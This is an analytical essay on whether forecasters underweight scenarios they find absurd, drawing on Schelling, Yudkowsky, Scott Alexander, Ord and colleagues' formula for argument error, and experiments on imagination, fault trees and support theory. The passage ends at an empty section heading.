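# Do forecasters underweight scenarios they find absurd?

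## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Forecasters may reject a scenario because it sounds outlandish, before they have looked at the evidence for it, and so give it too low a probability or leave it out altogether. An early statement of this idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a history of what American officials knew before Japan's surprise attack on Hawaii in December 1941. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. "Rarely has a government been more expectant," Schelling wrote, in a passage that the blog SKMurphy (2018) reprints. "We just expected wrong."

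Schelling attributed this to a tendency among planners to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". In his account, a contingency they have not considered seriously looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and see no need to consider it seriously.

No step in this chain relies on evidence. The first step concerns only the planners' habits of attention, and the last can be sensible, since nobody can plan for everything. The error is in the middle step, which treats a feeling of strangeness as an estimate of probability. Schelling thought the attack on Pearl Harbor a good example because a little reasoning would have raised its estimated probability. The attack may have been a long shot for Japan, but so was war with the United States, and once Japan had decided on war the attack hardly looked reckless. The chance of the attack was the chance of war multiplied by the chance of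 the attack given war, and the second was not small, but a planner who recoils from the whole scenario never does this calculation.

Still, the chain does not by itself show that people underrate strange scenarios, because it would run the same way for a real threat as for nonsense. If most strange ideas are nonsense, a planner who rejects them all unread will usually be right. To find out whether this habit reduces accuracy, one would have to count how many of the rejected scenarios come true.

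### Neglect, dismissal and unpreparedness

A government or firm can be unprepared for an event without having misjudged any probability, so it helps to treat neglect, dismissal and unpreparedness as separate failures.

In neglect, the scenario never comes up, so nobody assigns it a probability, even a low one. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, calls the result a "fundamental surprise". Bar, a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, applies the term to the attacks of September 11, 2001, because US agencies had no instructions to look for hijacked airliners being used as weapons. Everyday imagination seems similarly narrow. When Quinn, Campbell and Keane (2019), in *The Expected Unexpected & Unexpected Unexpected*, asked people to "think of the unexpected" in everyday situations, most answers stuck close to the details supplied and named familiar disruptions and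 common ways for plans to fail. These were small domestic scenarios, far from war planning, but Schelling made a similar complaint about governments, that they had a "poverty of expectations" and fixed on dangers that were "familiar rather than likely".

In dismissal, somebody raises the scenario and others reject it as outlandish. This can be hard to distinguish from neglect. According to Project Syndicate's *Black Swans of August*, some terrorism experts warned before 2001 that foreign terrorists might try to blow up tall American office buildings, but those in power did not take the warnings seriously. The September 11 attacks therefore count as neglect if the scenario is "terrorists fly airliners into buildings" and as dismissal if it is "terrorists destroy an office tower". Anyone counting such failures has to decide first how to describe the event and whose judgement to assess.

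Experts sometimes wrongly rule out a scenario for reasons other than absurdity, and those cases fall outside the claim. Bar uses "situational surprise" for threats that an intelligence service knew about but thought improbable at the time, and gives the Yom Kippur War of 1973 as an example. Israeli analysts had ample signs that Egypt and Syria meant to attack, but gave them less weight than a preconception about the enemy that ruled out an attack. An attack by two hostile neighbours was not a bizarre scenario, so strangeness had little to do with the low estimate.

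Unpreparedness differs from underweighting because people can give a scenario a fair, low probability and still do nothing about it. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the binary*, divides warning into an analytical part (did anyone understand the threat in time?), a process part (did the warning reach the right people?) and a political part (were they willing to listen?). An accurate warning can stall in a bureaucracy or reach leaders who find the response too expensive. Leaders may even be right not to act. If the chance of a loss is 2% and a defence costs more than 2% of the loss it would prevent, a decision-maker who cares only about average cost will not build the defence, and one time in fifty the loss will occur and that decision will look foolish.

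Of the three failures, only neglect and dismissal support the claim that people underweight scenarios they find absurd. An undefended target is weak evidence for the claim because all three failures explain it equally well.

### Strange and improbable

Schelling's chain depends on the difference between being strange and being improbable, as lotteries illustrate. Goodwin and Wright point out in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that a UK national lottery draw could produce any of 13,983,816 sets of numbers. Each set has a chance of only about one in fourteen million, yet an ordinary draw astonishes nobody. A draw of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 would seem so strange that people would suspect a fault in the machine. *A structural model of intuitive probability* (2011) notes that most people without mathematical training fail to see that this combination is exactly as likely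 as 6, 17, 21, 28, 37 and 42.

Events that seem strange can also be quite likely. In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even, though most people find a match a remarkable coincidence. Other events seem strange only to people who have looked at a narrow record. Project Syndicate's commentary would reserve the phrase "black swan" for these events, which would have been less unexpected if forecasters had looked at more countries over a longer time.

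Here, a forecaster finds a scenario absurd if they reject it because it looks strange, before weighing the evidence for it. Someone who examines a strange scenario and gives it a probability of one in ten thousand has not treated it as absurd, and that probability may be exactly right.

### Probabilities, base rates and calibration

Judging whether a probability is too low usually requires many forecasts, because a single event either happens or does not. By the statistician A. P. Dawid's 1982 definition, a forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, events happen about as often as the forecaster said they would. In Goodwin and Wright's example, it should rain on 10% of the days for which the forecast said 10%.

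If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 separate scenarios a 1% chance, about one of them should happen. If five happen, the forecaster has probably been underweighting, which means giving a class of events a lower probability than the share of them that occur. The inference is strong if the scenarios are independent, because luck alone would produce five or more events in only about one in 290 such batches. Two events would be very weak evidence, since luck alone produces two or more in about a quarter of batches. The test can also miss underweighting. Even if the true chance were 3%, about one batch in five would contain at most one event, and the forecaster would seem well calibrated.

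Neglect escapes this check entirely. A scenario that never came up is not among the hundred, so its occurrence does not spoil the score.

The probabilities often come from a base rate, the frequency with which events of a given kind have happened in the past. Base rates work best for broad classes with many cases. Goodwin and Wright observe that the number of terrorist attacks of all kinds in a year is easier to predict than the number of terrorist kidnappings in a week. There is no record of similar cases for something like the Gulf Stream ceasing to flow within twenty years. Even where a record exists, it can mislead, because it samples only the past, and very rare events with very large effects are the ones most likely to be missing from it. If an event has never happened, its probability could be zero, but it could also be one in five hundred.

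A forecaster can be well calibrated just by repeating the base rate every time, so *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats overall agreement between forecasts and outcomes as a minimal "sanity check" that can discredit forecasts but does little to support them. Overall agreement can also hide errors about strange scenarios. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to each of 1,000 scenarios, half strange and half ordinary, and twenty happen, the number the forecasts implied. If sixteen of the twenty were strange, the forecaster underweighted the strange half and overweighted the ordinary half, and the two errors cancelled. A test of the claim therefore has to compare forecasts with outcomes separately for strange and ordinary scenarios.

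### Surprises and hindsight selection

When an event that a forecaster gave a 1% chance happens, it counts against the forecast, but not by much. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, explains that such an event does not necessarily mean the forecasting system is poor, and that assessing a system takes many cases. The study found that even a full year of forecasts allowed only a limited check on heavy rain, because heavy rain is rare.

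Suppose two forecasters judge the same 100 scenarios, one giving each a 1% chance and the other 5%, and one scenario happens. The full record favours the forecaster who said 1% by about twelve to one, although the scenario that happened, taken alone, favours the one who said 5% by five to one. This is because each of the 99 scenarios that did not happen counts slightly in favour of the lower forecast.

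Historians of disasters mostly study the strange scenarios that came true and not the ones that people rightly dismissed. This hindsight selection is separate from the better-known problem that the signs of a disaster look clearer afterwards. Wohlstetter also described that problem, comparing people who look back on Pearl Harbor to readers who find the clues in a detective story easy to pick out after turning to the last page. A historian could avoid this problem completely by reconstructing exactly what officials knew at the time, but would still have chosen the case because it ended badly.

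Ikani finds that scholars across intelligence studies have concentrated on single cases of failure. Successes are harder to see and often stay classified, so histories of failure exaggerate underweighting. Averted threats can hide it, because a warning that leaders heed in time may look like a false alarm when the threat never materialises. If some strange scenarios failed to happen only because somebody took them seriously, a count of outcomes will make strange scenarios look less dangerous than they were.

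Selection can bias results even when data are plentiful. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, considers events that can happen at any time before a deadline, such as earthquakes. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year forecasts for California. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the forecast gave less than a 10% chance of anything above 6.7. Areas that have not had such an earthquake cannot be scored as having had none until 2038. Scoring only the settled cases before then includes the early earthquakes but leaves out these areas, which can make the forecasts look too low.

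Lehmann simulated a forecaster who knew the true odds of 100,000 random events, and found that the forecasts seemed systematically too low at every point before the last deadline had passed. The same effect appeared in 435,259 real forecasts on 2,018 questions from Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate predictions. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines still in the future. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they had done in 2021. Including those 35 questions raised the measured frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. That difference hardly matters for a forecast of 40%, but it is larger than a forecast of 1%. Researchers can avoid this bias by leaving out every question whose deadline has not passed, or by asking forecasters for a separate probability for each year and scoring the years that are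 already over.

### An ideal test

A clean test would start with a long list of scenarios, written before anyone knows the outcomes and by people other than the judges. Each scenario needs a precise description and a deadline. Before seeing the list, the judges would write down the possibilities that occur to them, which would show what they neglect. One group would then rate how strange each scenario sounds, and a separate group would give probabilities, because a person who has just called something a one-in-a-thousand chance may call it strange for that reason alone. The strangeness ratings have to be collected before the outcomes are known, because knowing that something happened changes how odd it seems.

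After the last deadline, the researchers would count every outcome, including the many scenarios that did not happen. They could grade the forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that rewards accurate probabilities, but the main test would be to compare strange and ordinary scenarios that had been given the same probability. If the strange ones happened more often than the ordinary ones, and more often than the forecasters said, strangeness had pushed the estimates too low. If the strange ones happened less often than the forecasters said, the claim would be wrong for those forecasters, however many famous surprises one could cite in its favor.

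If forecasters give strange scenarios a 1% chance and the true rate is 2%, detecting the difference with reasonable confidence takes roughly a thousand independent scenarios, enough for about twenty events to occur where the forecasts implied ten. That many are hard to find, because few strange scenarios have clear deadlines, and those about wars or financial crashes are rarely independent.

Existing evidence covers parts of this design. Theory and laboratory experiments can isolate the step from finding a scenario strange to giving it a low probability. Histories of attacks, pandemics and financial crises show how institutions treated strange warnings when the stakes were real. Forecasting tournaments and betting markets count the events that failed to happen along with those that did. Forecasts of AI progress since 2022 can already be scored on outcomes that once sounded outlandish. Probabilities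 for extreme AI outcomes, such as human extinction, have no outcomes to be scored against and can show only how much the estimates depend on who is asked and how.

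## Why strangeness can mislead, and why it is usually a good guide

Rejecting strange claims on sight is a heuristic, a shortcut that usually works. It becomes a bias only where it leads to predictable errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to work out where that happens in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007).

Yudkowsky starts from people's tendency to judge an event less probable the less it resembles what normally follows from a situation. This habit is nearly always right, since eggs do not unscramble themselves and water does not flow uphill. But helium balloons rise, and someone who had only ever watched things fall would reject a report of a rising balloon.

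Anyone who can calculate how fast a balloon will rise should trust the calculation over how things look, but people may struggle to believe it until they see the balloon go up. In 1913 the radio inventor Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling shares in a telephone company while predicting that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic. His accusers called his statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". People can resist statistics in the same way. Yudkowsky's example is research finding that extra spending on medicine has no net effect, which people may refuse to believe because medicine obviously cures. Refusing to look at that research would be a mistake whether or not its finding is right.

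Judging scenarios by how strange they seem also fails when surface patterns do not last. So much changes over fifty years that a scenario's resemblance to the present is weak evidence of how likely it is. Yudkowsky does not conclude that anything can happen, because he knows of no twentieth-century event that broke the conservation of energy, a law physicists had by 1850, even among the events that people in the nineteenth century would have found absurd. One commenter replied that nuclear reactions do break the law as physicists stated it in the 1850s, and that it survived only because Einstein showed that mass is a form of energy. Deep regularities therefore last longer than surface ones, but physicists sometimes have to revise them too.

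### Where to stop asking questions

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts these three cases but thinks they help only when somebody has already supplied facts that contradict the first impression. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, he defends an earlier post against a reader's objection. That post mocked Neom, a Saudi development that plans a building as tall as One World Trade Center and, in Alexander's description, as long as Ireland. Its main argument was that the plan was absurd.

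Alexander answers that every argument rests somewhere on a judgement that a possibility is too absurd to investigate. Suppose a critic calculates that Neom would cost ten times its budget. The critic is assuming that Saudi builders cannot work at a tenth of everyone else's cost. The critic could check that against earlier Saudi projects, but would still be assuming that the Saudis have not secretly developed an amazing building technology. Everyone stops checking at some point, and the difficulty is knowing when.

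Alexander offers only "parts of a mediocre answer". People can record their predictions, and if events they gave a 1% chance happen a third of the time, they will learn that they stop investigating too early. They can look again when someone they trust asks them to, and occasionally investigate something they feel sure about. They can also ask why a claim reached them. Nobody has any reason to think that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, so the idea deserves no thought. The Saudi government, however, had put $500 billion behind Neom, and a critic who dismisses the plan has to explain why it would do that. Alexander's explanation is that the king is a megalomaniac whom nobody dares to contradict, though he admits that he hates arguments from motive.

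Distrust of strange claims also protects people from persuasive nonsense. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. The book seemed obviously correct, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. A convincing argument should raise a person's confidence only to the extent that true claims produce convincing arguments more often than false ones do. If both produce them equally often, as seemed to happen when Alexander read ancient history, the argument is no evidence and the reader should keep their original opinion. Alexander thinks most people are in this position on most subjects and do well to refuse conclusions that sound weird. But only people willing to accept such conclusions can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

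### Worse than saying "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim about the long run. He wrote that over the last few centuries, dismissing predictions as absurd has done "worse than maximum entropy" at predicting the future, meaning worse than knowing nothing and giving every possible outcome the same probability.

A commenter doubted this because the things that looked absurd a century ago and have since happened are "a highly self-selected sample", chosen in hindsight. The same commenter remembered a list of predictions from 1900, of which perhaps half had come close to the truth. This is weak evidence either way, because it is a recollection and because the list contained changes that somebody in 1900 expected, not ones that everybody dismissed. Another commenter quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, "but they also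 laughed at Bozo the Clown".

Someone else defended Yudkowsky with an argument about scoring. If people give scenarios they call absurd a 1% chance and one in ten comes true, the occasional miss lowers their accuracy far more than all the correct dismissals raise it. This is true in comparison with a forecaster who said 10%, since one event in ten such scenarios is about four times as likely under a 10% forecast as under a 1% forecast. But the same result is about nine times as likely under a 1% forecast as under the 50% forecast of someone who claimed not to know. Saying 1% does worse than saying 50% only if more than about 15% of the dismissed scenarios come true. The threshold is about 5% for someone who says one in a million, and a single event is enough for someone who says zero.

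Yudkowsky does not say how many dismissed scenarios came true, and a share above 15% seems too high for a category that includes perpetual motion and most prophecies. So "worse than ignorance", as a claim about individual scenarios, probably holds only for people who treat "absurd" as "impossible".

### A rule that always answers no

Alexander (2022), in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, considers what such a rule is worth when it is right nearly every time. In the opening sketch, *The Security Guard*, a guard at a pillow shop concludes that every noise is the wind and stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock bearing the words "there are no robbers" would be right just as often, and the owners pay a guard to catch the other 0.1% of cases.

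Another sketch shows how institutions come to prefer the rock. A volcano has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year, and its warning signs are faint. Honest experts sometimes report that the lava looks odd, while members of a secret cult always say that the volcano is not erupting. The cultists are right every year, so the queen promotes them and punishes the experts who raised false alarms. After 500 years only cultists are left to advise, and the volcano erupts. The cultists' answer has a 99.9% chance of being right in any given year, but the chance of at least one eruption in 500 years is about 39%.

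Shared rules also create false confidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure that a threat is not real may consult several experts who all agree, and become 99.999% sure. The increase could be justified if the experts had examined the evidence separately. But if each of them only applied the rule that such threats never turn out to be real, their agreement adds no information, and the listener's estimate of the threat's probability is a hundred times too low.

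Alexander also imagines a futurist who answers every prediction of upheaval with "no it won't" and ends up with the best score. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, replied in *Rock is Strong* that such a futurist would lose badly as soon as one strange thing happened. Who is right depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Suppose 1,000 scenarios each have a true chance of 0.1%, and one of them happens. The squared gaps add up to 1 for a futurist who always said zero and 0.999 for a forecaster who said 0.1% each time. The Brier score hardly separates them, although Mowshowitz expected it to "explode". A logarithmic score is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so the futurist's penalty is infinite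 because he gave that one event a probability of zero.

Mowshowitz's better objection is that the rule's accuracy depends on what counts as ridiculous. Rejecting every perpetual-motion machine will never be a mistake, but an unfashionable Covid-19 drug could physically work, and Mowshowitz doubted that rejecting every such drug would be right even 98% of the time. Mowshowitz still recommends that good forecasters keep the futurist's rock on their desks, as a reminder not to give very high probabilities to weird ideas that seem right to them.

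### One strange event and some strange event

Suppose a forecaster faces 1,000 strange scenarios, each independent and with a true chance of 0.1%. The forecaster would be right to bet against every one of them. But the chance that none of them happens is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 63%. With 3,000 such scenarios, it is about 95%.

Each dismissal can thus be sound even if the expectation of a normal future is wrong. A planner may be right not to prepare for any particular one of the 1,000 contingencies, but a plan that works only if none of them happens will fail more often than not. Yudkowsky's strong claim is more convincing when it is about the future as a whole. Someone who expects the next fifty years to be much like the present may be giving a very low probability to what will happen, even if they would have been right to reject nearly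 every strange prediction put to them.

Small errors on single scenarios also add up. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 independent scenarios a 0.01% chance instead of 0.1%, each error is less than a tenth of a percentage point and would be almost impossible to detect. Together, though, the errors lower the implied chance that at least one scenario happens from 63% to under 10%.

The 63% figure assumes that the scenarios are independent. If all 1,000 have a common cause, so that either all happen or none does, the chance that at least one happens is only 0.1%. If they are mutually exclusive, like the tickets in a lottery with one winner, their probabilities add up to 100% and one of them is certain to happen. The expected number of events is one in all three cases, and the dependence affects only how likely they are to happen together.

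None of this is evidence for any particular scenario. Something strange will probably happen, which is a reason to keep reserves and flexible plans, but each of the 1,000 scenarios still has a one in 1,000 chance.

### When the estimate itself may be wrong

Sometimes a strange scenario does get a careful analysis, which produces a tiny probability. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, distinguishes the confidence a model produces from the confidence a person should have after allowing for mistakes in the model. Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Nobody should bet at those odds, because election models go wrong far more often than once in a billion times.

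Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Call the catastrophe X and let A mean that the argument about it is sound. A report can give only the probability of X on the assumption that its own argument is sound. But X can happen whether the argument is sound or flawed, and these two possibilities exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

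The upright bar means "given". Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of the catastrophe at one in 1,000. The part of the sum that assumes a sound argument is then about one in a billion, and the part that assumes a flawed one is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The same reasoning applies to an argument that something is impossible. Such an argument sets P(X | A) to zero, but P(X) is still above zero if the argument could be wrong.

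Error rates in science and medicine suggest that one in 1,000 is not too pessimistic a rate for serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong in roughly 1–2% of cases, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. These are rough comparisons, since a rounding error in a medical paper seldom overturns its conclusion.

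Arguments can fail in their calculations, their models or the theory behind them, and the examples Ord and colleagues give include failures of model and theory. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which supplies additional heat, so checking his calculations would not have revealed the mistake.

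The paper tests its method on the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, physicists had calculated a risk below two in a billion per year that it would produce a particle able to convert ordinary matter into a different, "strange" form. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

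The safety argument did turn out to have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but even if such collisions destroyed planets, anyone discussing the risk would live on a planet that had been lucky. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found this gap after the collider had run for five years. They repaired the argument and estimated an even lower risk from accelerators, below one in a trillion per year. The episode shows that experts miss flaws, and that a flaw in a safety argument need not mean danger.

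The formula is therefore only as accurate as its estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues concede is the hardest term to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, they calculated that if the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 would require the chance of disaster given a flaw to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. A reader who sees no reason why an unknown error in the physics should lead to disaster could reasonably choose a far smaller figure.

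Even so, we learn little from extremely small probability estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 legal paper, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the same collider. If the supporting argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the overall risk can be that small only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 10⁻³⁶, which nobody could know.

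A better way to lower the estimate is to find a separate argument that would still hold if the main one failed. Mangano and a colleague did this in the collider's safety analysis. Any black holes made there should evaporate at once. If they did not, cosmic rays would already have made similar ones, which would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. As with the experts who share a rule, the gain disappears if both arguments contain the same mistake.

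### Why imperfect models understate rare events

Uncertainty about a model can raise the estimated chance of a rare event, because errors in one direction change the estimate more than errors in the other. Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve. If the model has the spread right, the chance of an error more than four standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average is about 1 in 32,000. Now suppose the true spread is equally likely to be 20% smaller or 20% larger than the model assumes. The smaller spread makes the event almost impossible, but the larger one makes it so much more likely that the average chance rises to about 1 in 4,700, nearly seven times the original estimate.

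Taleb (2012), in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, extends this reasoning to errors in the estimate of the error, errors in that second estimate, and so on. He concludes that stopping at any level leads people to underestimate small probabilities. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) concludes that people should expect more extreme events in the future than their knowledge of the past suggests.

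Published measurements support the same conclusion. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared repeated measurements of the same scientific quantities with the uncertainties researchers had reported, and found large disagreements more often than those uncertainties implied. Judd (2018), in *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models*, used forecasts of sharp temperature drops at London's Heathrow airport to simulate forecasters offering odds to a better-informed opponent. The forecaster who took the model's probabilities at face value won more bets than those who allowed for error, but paid out enormous sums when unlikely drops occurred.

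This evidence concerns rare events, whether or not anyone finds them strange. It is a reason to distrust very small probabilities from a single model, even for ordinary events.

### Could this reasoning inflate any fantasy?

The possibility that any argument is flawed does not justify giving every wild prophecy a one in a million chance, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than one. Imagine 10,000 prophecies, each naming a different way for the world to end next year. Suppose the case against them has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and they have almost no chance if it is sound. For each to have a one in a million chance overall, each would need a one in 1,000 chance if the case is flawed, and those chances would add up to ten. They can average at most one in 10,000 if the case is flawed, so the average prophecy gets no more than about one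 in ten million overall. A believer who wants a higher probability for one prophecy has to lower it for others, which requires evidence for that one in particular.

The correction also lowers very high estimates. In Alexander's election, suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model is flawed, in which case the race is a coin toss. The challenger's chance rises from one in a billion to about one in 2,000, and the incumbent's falls to about 99.95%. The correction likewise lowers the estimate of a prophet who calls disaster practically certain. Moderate estimates hardly change; in Ord and colleagues' example, the correction might turn 10% into 10.001%.

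Ord and colleagues also answer the worry that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world. They reply that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Their method also doesn't require complete trust in their paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the remaining 10% still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times higher.

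*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses "Pascal's mugging", the objection that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can block almost any action by claiming it risks a large enough disaster. The formula cannot answer this objection because it gives only a probability, not a rule for how much to sacrifice to avoid a remote harm. The paper considers the objection irrelevant to AI, where people claim probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny.

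## Experiments on how people judge rare and strange events

Experimenters can control what people know about a scenario and how they hear of it, but none of the experiments below combined strangeness ratings and probability estimates with a count of how many of the events happened. Those that came closest to measuring strangeness asked people, mostly children, whether odd events could happen at all.

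### Odd events that children call impossible

In 2007 the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children and adults which events could happen in real life. Some were ordinary, such as eating an apple, some were impossible, such as walking through a brick wall, and others were odd but possible, such as keeping a zebra as a pet or drinking onion juice. Most children aged four to six said that the odd events could not happen. Eight-year-olds accepted more of them, but still far fewer than adults, who accepted them about as readily as ordinary events. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026) reviews this study and the many that followed it.

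The children did accept some improbable events. When they saw a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally understood that somebody could pull out the red marble without looking, a chance of one in eleven. But they rejected events that were unlike anything they knew, which resembles the confusion Schelling saw in military planners. The rejection seems to arise when children make an explicit judgement. Stahl and Feigenson (2024), in *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable*, studied how 335 two- and three-year-olds learned after seeing surprising events, and found that even at that age children treat impossible and improbable events differently.

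Precedents persuade children better than explanations do. Children who have heard about someone with a pet elephant are more likely to believe that someone could have a pet zebra. Learning how a juicer makes pickle juice made cauliflower juice seem more possible to them, but learning how it makes apple juice did not. Six- and seven-year-olds could suggest a way to get a peacock, such as buying one at a pet store, and still insist that nobody could have one.

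Adults mostly outgrow the tendency to call improbable events impossible. Hurrying them makes them more likely to call immoral acts impossible, but it does not have this effect for improbable events. They may still rely on precedent, because their judgments of whether an event is possible closely follow how similar it seems to past events. Most people agree that someone could live to 120 but not to 200. Few know a biological reason for the limit, but they have heard of people who lived a little past 100.

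Reasoning from precedent works well for estimating lifespans but would work badly for the first event of its kind. However, participants in these studies answered yes-or-no questions about harmless oddities, and an adult who agrees that a pet zebra is possible could still overrate or underrate its probability. The studies therefore support Schelling's account of how people react to the unfamiliar, but they don't show that this reaction makes adults' probabilities too low.

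### Scenarios that are easy or hard to picture

Imagining an event tends to make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 undergraduates imagine the result of the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. In other experiments, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

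If people judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it, trying and failing to picture it should lower their estimate. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985). They told students about an invented disease said to be spreading on campus. Some students were told it had familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others were told it had symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Trying to imagine the disease made students think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were familiar, and less likely when they were hard to picture.

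Someone who tries and fails to picture a strange scenario may become more confident that it will not happen, which is a problem for the common advice that planners should imagine the unthinkable. The experiment used an invented disease with no true rate, so it shows in which direction difficulty imagining an outcome changes an estimate, but not whether the estimate ends up too low.

### Causes left off a list

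*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) showed how little people notice when a possibility is missing. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. The study's full tree for a car that fails to start had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People estimated how many out of 100 failures belonged to each branch.

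Students who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems" and another 39% to the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism together. A second group saw a tree without those three branches. If they had noticed what was missing, their figure for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. A third group saw a tree without the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. Their figure should have been about 61% but was only 23%. Experienced mechanics did better, but still raised the figure by only about half as much as they should have.

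Part of this may be reasonable. People given a diagram by a researcher may assume that it includes the main causes, and would then be right to assign a low probability to "all other problems". But this doesn't fully justify the mechanics' estimates, because they knew that batteries and starters fail.

People underweighted even ordinary causes, such as a flat battery, when those causes were missing from the list, so a scenario does not have to seem absurd to be neglected. Because the estimates had to add up to 100, the probability taken from the missing causes went to the ones still listed. A planner who leaves out a strange scenario will therefore tend to overrate the familiar ones, and adding a category for "something else" will correct only part of the error.

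### Naming the parts raises the total

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They suggested that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of description A, when the alternative is B, is A's share of the total support:

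P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the parts of A reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, so it usually increases the support for A. If A has a support of 1 and B has 4, the judged probability of A is 20%. If listing A's parts raises its support to 2, the judged probability rises to 33%, though the event is the same.

Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen American had died of various causes. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%, but the estimates for heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" added up to 73%. The average estimate for "unnatural causes" was 32%, but the estimates for accidents, homicide and "other unnatural causes" added up to 53%. The true share of unnatural deaths was about 8%, so the estimate for the whole category was already much too high, and asking about its parts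 separately raised the total further.

The gap was smaller when students estimated how many people out of 100 die of each cause. Their estimates for the individual natural causes then added up to 67, against 56 for the category as a whole, and their estimates for the unnatural causes added up to 53, against 39 for that category. So the way a researcher asks for a probability affects the size of the error, as it does when people estimate the risk of human extinction as a percentage or as "1 in X".

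Naming the parts of an event sometimes lowers the total probability people give it. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports cases in which the probabilities of two alternatives that cover every possibility add up to less than 100%. Psychologists have also found that people give a category a lower probability when it is described using unusual members. For example, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" to be less likely than death from "disease", apparently because the weak examples drew attention away from the strong ones. Illustrating a broad danger with its most bizarre form may therefore make the whole danger seem less likely.

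### Rare causes of death

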